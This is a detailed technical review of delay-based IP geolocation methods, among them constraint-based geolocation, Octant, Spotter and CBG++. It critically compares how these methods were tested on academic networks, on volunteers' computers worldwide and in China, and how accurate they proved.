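The four-machine calibration used earlier to explain the bestline shows the size of the effect. Its line passed through the points at 200 and 1,000 km. Without the machine at 1,000 km, the best line passes through the points at 200 and 1,500 km, with a slope of about 0.0177 and an intercept of about 1.5 ms. This line converts the missing machine's delay of 17 ms to 878 km, which is 122 km too short. With dozens of machines in the calibration, the line would often move less. The points that the lines touched may also have belonged mostly to a few very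 well-connected machines, and the misses would then have been concentrated on those machines. Still, one disc that is too small is enough to exclude a target, and each target was exposed to as many as two on average.

The error distances may also have been smaller as a result. When a landmark's line touches a target's point, the formula returns the exact distance between the two, whatever route the cables take. If this happens for three landmarks on different sides of a target, their discs meet only at the target's location and the error is zero. The machines with the fastest connections are the most likely to have many lines touching their points. Some of the smallest European errors could have arisen this way, though the published results don't show how many. The GeoPing-like methods could not return the target's own location, so the comparison with them was somewhat unequal.

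A proper leave-one-out test on the same machines would have fixed this problem but would still have had too few targets to support a strong claim about misses. If a method finds all of 137 independent targets, its true miss rate could still be about 2%. That rate would be acceptable for advertising, but a regulator checking thousands of machines could expect dozens of false alarms.

The tests also did not show how well the method works on other kinds of machine. Every target belonged to the same project as its landmarks and was in the same well-connected region, so the delay at the far end of the calibration paths was a good guide to the delay at the target. This may not be true for a server in a commercial data centre or a home computer. When Weinberg and colleagues tried the method on volunteers' computers in 2018, the regions it estimated sometimes did not contain the computers.

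The geography was also favourable, because both networks covered a continuous area of land and most targets had landmarks on several sides. Porto, at the edge of the European network, is an example of what can happen when a target does not. A target on another continent would be in an even worse position, since all the landmarks would be on the same side of it and their messages might share a few undersea cables.

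The targets were also unusually easy to measure. A company that wants to locate a stranger's computer can't expect ten weeks of measurements from it, and many machines don't answer pings at all. For those machines, Gueye and colleagues proposed using traceroute to find a router a few steps away and locating that instead, which is less accurate. They also pointed out that the method locates the proxy if a target's traffic is relayed through one. None of the tests included a target that was behind a proxy or didn't answer pings.

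The tests establish less than the headline figures suggest. They show that in two dense research networks, delays followed distance closely enough for a calibrated method to produce regions the size of a metropolitan area or a small state. The findings on localized delays and shared paths are also solid, because they do not require the target to have been left out of the calibration.

### The Stanford replication of 2018

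Stanford students replicated the work in spring 2018, fifteen years after the original data were collected. They were taking CS 244, a graduate networking course taught by Nick McKeown, and worked from the 2006 journal version. Mark Crovella, one of the four original authors, mentions the replication in *Network Location*, a Boston University list of his publications. He writes that the students' report puts the original results in context and shows that they still held in 2018, but he gives no figures. The report is probably "Triangulation Using RTT", listed among the 2018 projects on the course's public blog, Reproducing Network Research.

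How much weight this deserves depends on what the course required of its students. *Learning Networking by Reproducing Research Results* (Yan and McKeown, 2017) describes the course as it ran from 2012 to 2016. Students worked in pairs for three weeks. Each pair chose a figure or table central to a published paper, contacted the original authors, and tried to recreate the experiment behind it. They then published their code, and another group of students had to be able to download it and get the same results.

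Students in the course got high marks for recreating an experiment whether or not their results matched the paper's, so a pair that found the 2004 method performing badly would have had no reason to hide it. Yan and McKeown thought students learned a great deal when the results didn't match, and in some cases the students made a strong case that the original research contained errors.

However, the standard for success was loose. The new results had to be similar in shape to the original ones, and the students had to be able to justify any differences. A curve of error distances from 2018 could have the same shape as one from 2004 even if its median were twice as large. The second group checked the code but not the design, since running the same program on the same data would repeat any design mistake.

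This matters most for coverage, because if the students followed the paper's procedure and fitted the bestlines to all the machines, their regions would also have contained every target, whatever data they used. The replication is therefore modest evidence that the method's accuracy was not peculiar to the networks of 2003, but a faithful copy of the original test could not have shown how often the method's regions miss a machine that was not used to fit the bestlines.

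## Models that add routes, minimum distances and probabilities

The 2004 method uses only a maximum distance from each landmark. Between 2006 and 2011, three research groups tried to learn more from similar measurements by adding the routes that messages take, minimum distances, and probabilities. Each addition improved results in the group's own tests, but each depends on an assumption about the network that the 2004 method does not need.

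### Locating the routers as well as the target

*Towards IP Geolocation Using Delay and Topology Measurements* (Katz-Bassett et al., 2006) begins by testing existing methods that use only end-to-end delays, measured over the whole path between landmark and target. These methods did little or no better than much simpler ones. Their errors also depended strongly on the distance from the target to the nearest landmark, even when a method combined delays from many landmarks. If that holds generally, distant landmarks add little, and constraint-based geolocation, like shortest ping, works mostly because a landmark happens to be near the target.

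The alternative, topology-based geolocation, uses traceroute to find the routers on each path and the delay to each router. It then solves for the locations of the routers and the target together.

Suppose landmark A measures a delay of 30 ms to a target and 29 ms to the last router before it. Landmark B is much closer to the target but measures 15 ms because its traffic takes a long detour. Under the fibre rule, these end-to-end delays place the target within 3,000 km of A and 1,500 km of B. But B also measures 1 ms to the last router on A's path, so that router is within 100 km of B. The link from the router to the target adds only 1 ms to A's delay, so the target should be within 100 km of the router and therefore within 200 km of B.

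With hundreds of such paths, finding the locations becomes an optimization problem. Laki, Mátray and colleagues (2010), in *A model based approach for improving router geolocation*, wrote out a version that combines topology with the discs of the 2004 method. The unknowns are the coordinates of every router and target. The program looks for the coordinates that

minimise Σ *E*ⱼ²

subject to

- *s*(*L*, *n*) ≤ *R* for each landmark *L* and each machine *n* whose delay it measured,
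- *s*(*n*ⱼ₋₁, *n*ⱼ) = *c*ⱼ + *E*ⱼ for each link *j* between neighbouring machines.

Here *s* is the great-circle distance, *R* is the distance limit from the delay, *c*ⱼ is the estimated length of a link and *E*ⱼ is the error in that estimate. A solution must satisfy the distance limits, but its link lengths can differ from the estimates, with a penalty that grows with the square of the error.

The program also needs information on which addresses belong to the same router. A router has a separate IP address for each of its connections, so traces that reach it from different directions list it under different addresses. Laki and colleagues ran a tool that detects such duplicates on their European data and merged 1,192 addresses into 768 machines.

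Estimated link lengths are the weak point of the approach. They come from subtracting one round-trip time from another, which assumes that replies from neighbouring machines return by the same route. In the example, the last router's 29 ms round trip to A might include a 5 ms detour on the way back that the target's replies avoided. The last link would then account for 6 ms instead of 1 ms, and the target could be 600 km from the router. The optimization can also shift such errors from one machine to another, and *Octant* (Wong, Stoyanov and Sirer, 2007) points out that it may misplace the target to fit the routers better. The optimization can do little for a target that always appears behind the same router, because one link length gives a distance from that router but no direction.

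Katz-Bassett and colleagues reported that topology substantially reduced the error on two networks with a lot of structure, the American research network Abilene and the commercial carrier Sprint. For networks with too little structure, they added outside hints about location, which they first checked against the measurements. With everything combined, the median error on their university machines was 67 km, compared with 228 km for the best earlier method. Because this result includes the hints, it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the routes.

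The 2010 European test is more informative on this point because it added one kind of measurement at a time. Only 11 or 12 landmarks were online. The targets were 41 router addresses in known places, chosen to be far from any landmark. Of these, 20 were inside the area the landmarks enclosed.

| Measurements used | Mean error, all 41 | Mean error, the 20 enclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip times | 304 km | 305 km |
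| Round-trip times, minus processing delay | 246 km | 251 km |
| The same, plus link lengths | 213 km | 281 km |
| Round-trip times minus processing, plus one-way delays | 177 km | 156 km |
| All of these | 169 km | 149 km |

Using link lengths improved accuracy on the full set but increased the mean error for the 20 enclosed routers, whose geometry should have made them the easiest to locate. This is consistent with the criticism that the optimization can reduce one machine's error by increasing another's, although 20 targets are too few to be sure.

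A simple correction for processing delay was more consistent. Laki and colleagues subtracted 0.1 ms for every router passed in either direction and 0.3 ms for the target to generate its reply. Most of the reply times they measured were between 0.3 and 1 ms, and they chose the low end to avoid subtracting too much. They then converted half the remaining time to distance at 0.47 times the speed of light in a vacuum, the highest speed they had seen between neighbouring routers (the average was 0.27). For an RTT of 20 ms over ten routers each way, this gives a limit of 1,248 km, compared with 1,410 km without the subtractions. If the routers on a path take less than 0.1 ms each to process a packet, the formula subtracts too much and the limit may be too short.

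One-way delays brought the largest gain. If two landmarks have synchronized clocks, the delay from one to the other limits the length of the path between them, and therefore where its routers can be. For landmarks 1,400 km apart with a path of at most 1,500 km, every router on the path must be inside an ellipse less than 540 km wide. This works for routers between two landmarks, but it can't locate a machine at the end of a path unless that machine also has an accurate clock and takes part in the measurement.

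### Octant's rings

*Geolocalization on the Internet through Constraint Satisfaction* (Wong, Stoyanov and Sirer, 2006) outlined a system called Octant, and the full version followed in 2007. Octant's most distinctive idea is the negative constraint, a minimum distance between a landmark and the target. A long delay suggests that the target is far away, so each landmark can rule out a disc around itself as well as everything beyond its maximum distance, leaving a ring.

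Octant gets both radii from the measurements between landmarks. For each landmark, it plots the distances to the other landmarks against the delays and draws the convex hull of the points, the shape a rubber band would make around them. At a given delay, the top of the hull is the maximum distance and the bottom is the minimum.

This example adds a fifth machine to the four-machine calibration used to explain the bestline. The landmark measures 5, 13, 17 and 28 ms to machines 200, 600, 1,000 and 1,500 km away. The fifth machine is only 300 km away but takes 19 ms because its route is poor. It doesn't change the bestline, but it determines most of the lower edge of the hull. For a target that answers in 20 ms, the hull gives a maximum distance of 1,136 km and a minimum of 433 km. Without the fifth machine, the minimum would be 1,020 km, so a landmark with no badly connected neighbours would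 rule out far too large an area.

The maximum distance is also riskier than the bestline's, which is 1,200 km for the same delay. A bestline runs along one edge of the hull and stays outside it elsewhere, so the hull never allows a longer distance than the bestline within the range of measured delays. Because the hull becomes unreliable at long delays, where a landmark has few measurements, Wong and colleagues cut it off at a chosen delay. Beyond the cutoff, the minimum stops growing and the maximum gradually approaches the fibre limit.

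The feasible region is the area inside all the maximum distances and outside all the minimum ones. Unlike the region in the 2004 method, it can have holes or consist of separate pieces. Its centroid might then fall in a hole, where the target can't be. Octant instead picks thousands of random points within the region and reports the one with the smallest total distance to the others.

### Heights, routers and weights

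Minimum distances rest on the assumption that nearby machines answer quickly. Wong and colleagues report that messages from home subscribers in Ithaca, New York, to Cornell University, less than a mile away, travelled about 1,300 km through other cities before returning to Ithaca. The round trip, at 1,300 km each way, takes 13 ms in fibre, so a minimum distance could easily exclude a house next door to the landmark.

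Octant tries to correct for delays like this by giving each machine a "height", the part of its delay that is present whatever the other end of the path is. Three landmarks *a*, *b* and *c* measure the delays between them and subtract the time a signal would need over the great-circle distances. If the remainders are 7 ms for *a* and *b*, 9 ms for *a* and *c*, and 6 ms for *b* and *c*, the heights satisfy

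- *a*′ + *b*′ = 7
- *a*′ + *c*′ = 9
- *b*′ + *c*′ = 6

which gives *a*′ = 5, *b*′ = 2 and *c*′ = 4. A similar set of equations gives the target's height together with a rough location, which Octant discards. If the target's height is lower than the landmarks' heights, Octant lengthens the maximum distances, and if it is higher, Octant shortens the minimum distances.

This helps when a landmark has calibrated against slow machines and then pings a fast one. It also handles the Ithaca case, as long as all of a machine's traffic takes the same detour. If only some of its routes are indirect, no single height is right for all of them.

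To account for irregular detours, Octant also locates the routers on the path and uses them as extra landmarks. Street-level geolocation later extended this idea to web servers. Each router's location is uncertain, so Octant widens the ring. If a router is within 50 km of a point, and the target is between 100 and 300 km from the router, then the target is between 50 and 350 km from the point. Octant also uses city names in router names where it can. This makes the routers more precise landmarks but reintroduces a reliance on operators' labels, which are sometimes wrong. Octant's measurements showed that some routers were several hundred miles from the locations their names indicated.

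With so many constraints, some will be wrong, so Octant gives each one a weight that falls exponentially as the delay increases. It scores each part of the map by adding up the weights of the constraints that part satisfies. Its estimated region starts with the highest-scoring area, and it adds others until the region reaches a chosen size or total weight.

The earlier example with three landmarks shows why weighting helps. When congestion had raised the slope of the third bestline to 0.020, the three discs overlapped only in a 114 km² sliver that did not contain the target. A weighted version would rank the sliver first and might then add the rest of the area shared by the first two discs, which contains the target. The region would grow to about 82,000 km², more than 700 times the size of the sliver. Whether this area is added depends on the threshold; at 100 km², Octant would stop at the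 sliver and miss the target.

Octant can also use geography, either by cutting oceans and uninhabited areas out of the region or by giving more weight to cities. This assumes that the target is where people live, which is true of most computers but not of all data centres.

### How Octant performed

Wong and colleagues tested Octant on 51 PlanetLab machines in North America, using each in turn as the target. They also tested it on 53 public traceroute servers run by companies and academic institutions, with 32 PlanetLab machines as landmarks. They compared Octant with the 2004 method, which they call GeoLim, and with GeoPing and GeoTrack. GeoTrack, also from 2001, reports the location of the last router on the path whose name reveals where it is.

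| | Octant | 2004 method | GeoPing | GeoTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median error, PlanetLab | 35 km | 143 km | 109 km | 156 km |
| Largest error, PlanetLab | 278 km | 620 km | 1,724 km | 4,360 km |
| Median error, traceroute servers | 40 km | 90 km | 249 km | 80 km |

Octant had the smallest error by every measure in the table. The 2004 method had a larger median error than GeoPing on the first set and a larger one than GeoTrack on the second, which supports what Katz-Bassett and colleagues had found.

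The coverage results matter more for checking a claimed location. With 50 landmarks, the 2004 method returned an empty region for more than 29% of the PlanetLab targets, so its coverage was at most 71%. The original test's 100% coverage, on a similar kind of network, depended on a calibration that apparently included the targets. That procedure can't produce an empty region, so Wong and colleagues almost certainly left each target out, which is a fairer test.

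The 2004 method located about 80% of the targets with 10 landmarks, but the share fell as more landmarks were added and underestimates of distance accumulated. Octant located more than 90% on average once it had more than 15 landmarks, and its share did not fall as more were added. Its regions were also smaller, about a sixth of the size of the 2004 method's with few landmarks and half the size with 50.

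Wong and colleagues then switched off parts of Octant to see which ones mattered. Using routers as extra landmarks reduced the error distance the most. Weights contributed most to coverage, about 33%. Even without weights, Octant's regions contained the target more often than those of the 2004 method. The cutoff and the height correction are the more likely explanations, because both can loosen the limits. The hull can't be the reason, since it only tightens them.

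Minimum distances are the feature that most distinguishes Octant from the 2004 method, but they were not switched off separately, so the test doesn't show how much they contributed or whether they caused some of the misses. Octant's median error of 35 km also depends on router names as well as timing, and the names were useful about half the time.

The traceroute servers were a better test in one respect, because they weren't on the same network as the landmarks. However, their owners had supplied the locations, and many were wrong. Wong and colleagues removed any server whose stated location broke the fibre limit or disagreed with a commercial database. This was reasonable, but it probably also removed some correctly labelled servers that were hard to locate.

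### Spotter's single model

Laki, Matray and colleagues (2011) replaced fixed distance limits with probabilities in *Spotter*. They had found that delay and distance followed much the same statistical pattern for every landmark, so Spotter fits one model to the calibration measurements of all landmarks. If 50 landmarks ping one another, each has 49 measurements of its own, but together they have 1,225 pairs. One bad measurement has much less influence on a model fitted to all of these than on a bestline that touches two points.

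The model works in three steps:

1. For each delay *d*, it estimates the mean *μ*(*d*) and the standard deviation *σ*(*d*) of the distances between machines with that delay. Weinberg and colleagues, who later rebuilt Spotter, found that the paper says only that "a polynomial" fits these two curves, so they had to choose its degree themselves.
2. It treats the distance *s* to the target as normally distributed, which gives the familiar bell curve:

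   *f*(*s*) = 1/(√(2π) *σ*(*d*)) × exp(−(*s* − *μ*(*d*))² / 2*σ*(*d*)²).

On the map, this makes a ring with blurred edges around the landmark, because the model assigns equal probability to every direction. *Complex Geography of the Internet Network* (Kallus, Hága and colleagues, 2011) shows three such rings, one per landmark, crossing at the most probable location. The method divides the Earth's surface into small triangles of nearly equal area and, for each one, multiplies the probabilities from all the landmarks.

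Projecting an octahedron onto the globe gives eight triangles, which are then repeatedly split into four. After eight rounds of splitting, there are 524,288 triangles with an average area of about 970 km².

The multiplication follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, if two conditions hold. First, before any measurement, triangles of equal size must be equally likely to contain the target, even those in the ocean. *The Network Geography of the Internet*, a 2011 set of slides by Hága, describes a variant that relaxes this condition by using population density. Second, the delays must be independent given the target's location. Shared routes and slow access lines break this condition because they affect the delays for many landmarks at once.

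*An IP Geolocation Approach Based on Smartphones of a Mobile Crowdsourcing System* (Sallusti, 2013), a University of Pisa thesis written in cooperation with Spotter's developers, criticizes Spotter's use of a single model for all landmarks. Sallusti calls the single model the most important and most controversial hypothesis of the approach, and objects that the developers had published only a few tests of it. For example, if a landmark's slow access line adds 10 ms to every measurement, the intercept of that landmark's bestline removes the extra delay. Spotter has no separate correction for each landmark, so it would place the target too far away.

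Sallusti also says that Spotter reports a region by joining the three most probable triangles. At the resolution in the example, this region is always about 2,900 km², so its size doesn't show whether the probabilities are concentrated in one city or spread across half a continent. That information is in the full set of probabilities.

### One delay under each model

For the 20 ms delay in the earlier example, the bestline and the hull come from the same five calibration measurements. Spotter's curve would require measurements from many landmarks, so the mean of 800 km and standard deviation of 250 km used here are invented.

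| Model | Where a 20 ms delay puts the target | Is 150 km still possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre limit | within 2,000 km | yes |
| Bestline | within 1,200 km | yes |
| Octant's hull | between 433 and 1,136 km | no |
| Spotter's curve | most likely about 800 km away, with a 95% chance of 310 to 1,290 km | yes, but very unlikely |

In the last column, the target is only 150 km away. The bestline predicts a minimum delay of about 4 ms, but a queue or a detour adds 16 ms to every ping. Both discs still contain the target. Octant's ring excludes it, although the weights or the height correction might bring it back. Spotter never excludes a location, and its curve at 150 km is about a thirtieth of its peak height. That penalty is mild if other landmarks disagree with this one. But if three landmarks are all 150 km from the target and all measure the same extra delay, Spotter multiplies their penalties,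 which reduces the score of the true location by a factor of about 25,000. A single slow access line could cause this, because the model counts one fault as three independent observations.

When a target 1,300 km away answers unusually fast, the bestline and the hull both exclude its true location, while Spotter's curve still gives that location about a seventh of the peak value. Spotter therefore tolerates an error from one landmark better than a bestline does, but it can give a wrong location a very high probability when many landmarks are wrong in the same way.

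The fibre limit is the least precise of these models, but it is sometimes enough. Hága measured delays from Pamplona in Spain to 4,000 Google addresses and applied the limit without calibration. For 47% of the addresses, the limit was shorter than the distance to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, so those machines could not be there.

### What tests on academic networks could establish

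A comparison on the same machines can show which method works best on that kind of network. On North American PlanetLab machines in 2006, Octant outperformed the 2004 method by too large a margin to be luck. The absolute figures are less certain. Coverage of 90% on 51 targets means about five misses, which is compatible with a true rate from about 79% to 97%.

PlanetLab also suited the assumption behind minimum distances. Wong and colleagues plotted delay against distance for a landmark at the University of Rochester and found a large empty area where nearby machines with long delays would have appeared. They concluded that few of the links were seriously congested and saw an opportunity to use negative constraints. The same data can't show whether home connections or busy commercial networks behave similarly. Weinberg and colleagues cite later work on China's internet which found that minimum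 distances are invalid when routers have long queues.

Spotter's developers tested it on a much larger set of targets, which included PlanetLab machines and more than 23,000 routers whose locations CAIDA had collected for comparing geolocation methods. *On the Network Geography of the Internet* (Mátray, Hága and colleagues, 2011) reports a median error of about 30 km for the routers. Sample size is not a concern here, but routers are easier to locate than most computers because they are concentrated in big cities where many cables meet and have no slow access line of their own.

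The same group used Spotter to map 16,065 router addresses found on paths between PlanetLab machines, and it returned a location for 15,339. The researchers then ran Spotter five times and discarded about 2,200 addresses whose estimated location did not stay in the same city. Repeating the runs helps filter out noise, but it can't detect a permanent detour in the route, which gives the same wrong location every time.

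Their map also contains evidence against using one model for the whole world. Mátray and colleagues compared the length of each route, measured from router to router, with the great-circle distance between its ends. Only 3.3% of routes between the United States and Europe were more than 1.5 times as long as the great circle, compared with 96% of those between Europe and East Asia, because most of that traffic went through the United States. The same delay therefore corresponds to a much shorter great-circle distance between Europe and East Asia than between the United States and Europe, and a single curve relating delay to distance has to average the two. The locations come from Spotter itself, so the exact percentages may be off, but a difference this large is unlikely to be an artefact.

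Messages from Britain to Hong Kong went east across Europe and Asia, and the replies continued east across the Pacific and the United States, so a ping could circle the globe in about 300 ms. At the speed of light in fibre, a 300 ms round trip allows a distance of up to 30,000 km, which excludes nowhere on Earth. A model that also derives a minimum or most likely distance from such a delay could place Hong Kong much too far from Britain. A test confined to North America could not have revealed this problem. When Weinberg and colleagues later tried versions of Octant and Spotter on computers around the world, simpler models did better overall.

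## Tests on volunteers' computers around the world

Weinberg and colleagues wanted to locate VPN companies' servers, which could be in almost any country. Earlier tests of delay-based methods had covered the United States, Europe or China, and nobody had thoroughly tested the methods worldwide. The researchers therefore first tried four methods on 190 computers whose users had said where they were. The landmarks had not calibrated against any of these computers, so this test could reveal the misses that the 2004 test could not.

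### Four methods and 190 computers

The researchers wrote their own versions of three published methods and added a fourth:

- The 2004 method, with its bestlines and discs.
- Quasi-Octant, which draws Octant's rings but leaves out the features that Weinberg and colleagues considered dependent on traceroute, including the height correction.
- Spotter, with cubic curves for the mean and the spread of the distances. More flexible curves followed accidental features of the calibration data too closely.
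- A hybrid, which takes its distances from Spotter's curves but draws a ring around each landmark, as Octant does. The ring extends five standard deviations on either side of the mean.

For every method, the researchers removed oceans, lakes and the polar regions from the predicted area. They kept all islands, however remote, because some VPN companies claimed to have servers in places like Pitcairn.

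The landmarks came from RIPE Atlas, which had 207 usable anchors when the work began in July 2016 and about 250 later. Timing all of them takes several minutes, so the researchers adopted a two-phase procedure that others had proposed. The software first timed three anchors on each continent to identify the target's continent, then timed 25 more landmarks there, chosen at random from the anchors and the more stable probes. A central server kept the delay–distance models up to date using the latest two weeks of pings.

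Forty volunteers from mailing lists and online forums took part, along with 150 people who were paid 25 cents each through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They gave their locations to within roughly 10 km. Most were in Europe and North America, as are most of the anchors, but enough were elsewhere for statistical analysis. Few people would install a measuring program for 25 cents, so the researchers built a web page that took the measurements in the browser.

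### The oldest method covered the most computers

Weinberg and colleagues cared most about coverage. They wanted to be certain that the area they named contained the server, even if that area was large.

| | Region contained the computer | Region contained it or came within 5,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 method | 90% | 97% |
| Quasi-Octant | about 50% | about 90% |
| Hybrid | about 50% | about 90% |
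| Spotter | at most 50% | at most 50% |

Half of Spotter's regions were more than 10,000 km from the computer, measured from the region's edge. The limits for Spotter follow from this one published figure. The 2004 method missed about 19 computers, roughly six of them by more than 5,000 km.

This reversed the result from North American PlanetLab machines, where Octant had located far more of the targets than the 2004 method. A score of 90% on 190 computers is consistent with a true rate of about 85% to 94%, so the gap between the 2004 method and the others is too large to be due to chance.

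The 2004 method achieved its coverage with much larger regions. All four methods placed the centres of their regions about equally far from the computers. For Spotter, this distance was probably often more than 10,000 km, since half of its regions were farther than that from the computer even at their nearest point. If the 2004 method's centres were about as far away, many of the regions that contained a computer must have been the size of a continent or larger. Such a region is enough to refute a claim that the computer is on the other side of the world, but not to distinguish France from Germany.

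### Why the more detailed models did worse

Weinberg and colleagues looked for the reason in the calibration data. Most points were far above the bestline, meaning that most delays were much longer than the fastest ones at the same distance. The 2004 method ignores these slow points, while Quasi-Octant and especially Spotter use them. If queues and detours cause most of the extra delay, the slow points contain little information about distance. A model fitted to them will underestimate how far a signal can travel in a given time, and its regions will be too small. Long queues also make minimum distances unreliable.

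Weinberg and colleagues thought congestion fitted their data best, but they also considered two explanations from earlier work. One was that detailed models might need a network with many alternative routes, as in Europe and North America. The other was that these models might have looked good only because researchers tested them on PlanetLab, which had fast academic connections. The PlanetLab explanation overlaps with congestion, since an academic network with spare capacity has short queues.

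The hybrid and Spotter use the same curves, but the hybrid's regions came within 5,000 km of about 90% of the computers, while Spotter's did so for at most half. Much of Spotter's error therefore came from multiplying the probabilities from all the landmarks rather than from the curves.

The curves also fit poorly. If distances followed a bell curve, a ring of five standard deviations would exclude the target about once in 1.7 million measurements. Even with 250 landmarks, the hybrid should have missed at most one computer in about 7,000, but it missed about half. Either the distances don't follow a bell curve or the delays to these computers were unlike the delays between anchors.

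### Were the newer methods treated fairly?

Quasi-Octant did not use routers as extra landmarks, the feature that had most improved Octant's accuracy in 2007. It also lacked Octant's height correction, which might have helped because many of the 190 computers were probably on home connections. Weinberg and colleagues left these features out because their eventual targets, VPN servers, did not allow traceroute. About 90% of the servers ignored pings, and roughly a third discarded the error messages that traceroute needs. The test is therefore a fair guide to how well Octant's rings work on such servers, but not to how well the full system would have located the volunteers' computers.

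The researchers had to choose the form of the curves in their version of Spotter, partly by guesswork. Better choices might have improved the results, but probably not enough to make the method useful, since it was off by more than 10,000 km half the time.

The browser measurements are a more serious problem, because the web page couldn't tell whether it had timed one round trip or two. A browser won't let a page send a ping or open a bare connection, so the page asked for an encrypted connection on the port that web servers use for unencrypted traffic, and timed how long the request took to fail. If the landmark had nothing running on that port, it refused the connection at once, and the failure took one round trip. If it had a web server there, the browser went on to send the first message of the encrypted exchange, and the failure took two.

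On a Linux computer this caused little trouble. The measurements fell into two clear groups, and delay rose with distance 1.96 times as steeply in the slower group as in the faster one. Results from two browsers and a dedicated command-line program did not differ significantly.

Measurements on Windows were much noisier. A third group had delays far too long even for two round trips, and these delays depended more on the browser than on the distance. The other measurements were also slow, and the line fitted to one round trip on Windows was almost the same as the line for two on Linux. At 5,000 km, both lines give a travel time of 214 ms. Most of the 190 participants used Windows.

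This kind of noise makes discs larger but can make rings exclude the target. Suppose the landmark whose five calibration measurements illustrated Octant's hull measures a target 400 km away, with a true RTT of 10 ms. The bestline puts the target within 533 km, and the hull puts it between 236 and 533 km, so both regions include it. If the browser counts two round trips and reports 20 ms, the bestline's limit grows to 1,200 km and the disc still includes the target, but the hull's ring now runs from 433 to 1,136 km and excludes it.

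The test therefore favoured the 2004 method, and Weinberg and colleagues accept that Quasi-Octant and Spotter might have done better with the command-line program. They argue that measurements taken through a VPN server also suffer extra noise and queuing, so a noisy test may be a realistic one. This is a reasonable defence of their choice of method for VPN servers, but it gives less support to their explanation, because the volunteers' results can't separate congestion in the network from delay inside Windows. The calibration data are better evidence for congestion and detours, because they came from anchors and involved no browsers.

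### Timing errors from software

The software used for timing can matter as much as the network. In *Appraising and improving the accuracy of smartphone and browser-based delay measurement* (2017), Weichao Li compared twelve ways of measuring delay in eight browsers on Linux and Windows. Most methods based on ordinary web requests added too much delay to ignore. For some, the added delay varied so much between browsers and operating systems that it would be very hard to correct for.

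On some operating systems, a common timing function lacked the millisecond resolution that many tools assumed and seriously underestimated round-trip times, which is more dangerous than overestimating them. If a clock advances only every 15 ms, for example, a reply that takes 12 ms can arrive before the clock has moved, and the program records a delay of zero. Repeating the measurement and keeping the smallest result makes the error worse, because it selects the readings that are too short.

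Better software reduces the error considerably. *WebRTC-based measurement tool for peer-to-peer applications and preliminary findings with real users* (2021) describes a test of WebRTC, which lets browsers exchange data directly. On two machines joined by a cable, with an artificial delay of 30 ms plus random variation, WebRTC measured times 0.3 to 3 ms longer than ping did. An extra 3 ms adds 300 km to a distance limit, although the paper treats the difference as negligible, which it is for a video call.

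Phones have the same problem. *MopEye* (2017) introduces an app for measuring mobile networks and compares its times, and those of another app, MobiPerf, with a direct record of the packets. MopEye's times were within 1 ms of the record, while MobiPerf's were off by 12 to 79 ms. At 100 km per millisecond, MobiPerf's errors correspond to 1,200 to 7,900 km.

Servers can give inconsistent times too, even with no browser involved. In August 2026, Ye and colleagues timed scanners when they connected, then immediately sent them pings and other probes. The median difference between the two kinds of measurement was 2.8 ms, but about a quarter of the 990,204 pairs differed by more than 10 ms. Some of this variation must come from the network changing from one moment to the next. A distance limit based on one exchange with a machine can easily be 1,000 km looser than another limit for the same machine.

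### Earlier and later results from China

Researchers in China had already found that simple methods could do better. In the main study, *IP-Geolocation Mapping for Moderately Connected Internet Regions* (2013), Li, Chen and colleagues collected 200,796 delays between 240 computers and 6,000 web servers around the country. The correlation between delay and distance was 0.37, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. Earlier studies had found correlations of 0.73 to 0.89 in North America and Western Europe.

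An empty area in their data had encouraged Wong and colleagues to use minimum distances. The same area was full in the Chinese data, because many nearby machines had long delays. Li and colleagues concluded that no minimum distance above zero was reliable, so they did not test Octant.

The maximum distances were valid but too large to be much use. A single bestline fitted to all the data overestimated distances by 2,152 km on average, although no two machines were more than 3,712 km apart.

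Li and colleagues proposed a version of shortest ping instead. A visitor's browser measured response times from web servers in 31 regional centres, then from servers in every city of the two regions with the fastest responses, about 102 servers in all. In a test on 424 visitors, the method placed 35% in the right city, with a median error of about 120 km. This error was about 37% lower than the 2004 method's and 70% lower than GeoPing's. For 18 visitors, the 2004 method's discs had no common area.

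The simple method that did best in China was shortest ping, and the 2004 method was one of those that did worse. The result supports Weinberg and colleagues' doubts about minimum distances, but not their preference for discs. The comparison may also have put the 2004 method at a disadvantage, because ordinary web servers don't measure delays to one another on request, so it probably had to do without a separate bestline for each landmark. Li and colleagues took the true locations from commercial databases and kept only visitors and servers whose locations several databases agreed on. Those addresses may be easier to locate than most.

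Ding, Luo and colleagues (2017), in *Delay-Distance Correlation Study for IP Geolocation*, traced the weak correlation between delay and distance to the connections between internet providers. They measured delays from 90 computers to 450 web servers. The correlation was 0.17 over all pairs, 0.61 to 0.69 when both machines used the same provider, and 0.03 to 0.31 when they used different providers. China had few exchange points where providers pass traffic to one another, mostly in cities such as Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. A message between two providers in a city far from these exchanges might travel to one of them and back, and wait in a queue there because the exchange was short of capacity.

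This suggests that a landmark in China needs more than one bestline. Ding and colleagues gave each landmark separate bestlines for its own provider and for the others, and used only landmarks whose delays followed distance closely. With these changes, the 2004 method's median error fell from 630 to 315 km. The gain is probably somewhat exaggerated, because they chose the landmarks using delays to the same 450 servers they then tried to locate. Neither version found a location for 28 of the servers.

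In *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation*, Cho, Weinberg and colleagues (2024), two of whom worked on the 2018 comparison, accept that detailed models can be useful within a city or province but consider them unreliable over longer distances. They cite a finding that one-way times above 30 ms probably depend more on other factors than on distance. They used one speed limit, 153 km per millisecond, for every path in their own tests.

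### CBG++

The 2004 method still missed one computer in ten because at least one disc was too small. Brief congestion during calibration was probably not the usual cause, because the calibration used two weeks of pings. Cho and colleagues later found that the smallest delays between anchors hardly changed over a day, with a correlation of at least 0.995 between any two hours. But that correlation is for the whole network, so a few landmarks could still have been badly congested.

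CBG++, the revised algorithm, deals with discs that are too small whatever the cause. It has four steps:

1. It limits the slope of every bestline, so that the implied signal speed is between 84.5 and 200 km per millisecond. In terms of RTT, the slope must be between 0.01 and about 0.0237 ms per km.
2. It draws a disc around each landmark using the fibre limit, and finds the largest set of these baseline discs that share a common area. That area is the baseline region.
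3. It draws the bestline discs and discards any that do not overlap the baseline region.
4. It finds the largest set of the remaining bestline discs that share a common area, and reports that area.

The upper speed is the speed of light in fibre, which the 2004 method already used. The lower speed is 84.5 km per ms, which is the greatest possible distance between two places on Earth (about 20,038 km, half the length of the equator) divided by 237 ms. A message that takes more than 237 ms in one direction could have gone through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, which can link any two points in the same hemisphere. Such a delay is not useful for estimating distance, so a bestline should reach the maximum distance by 237 ms.

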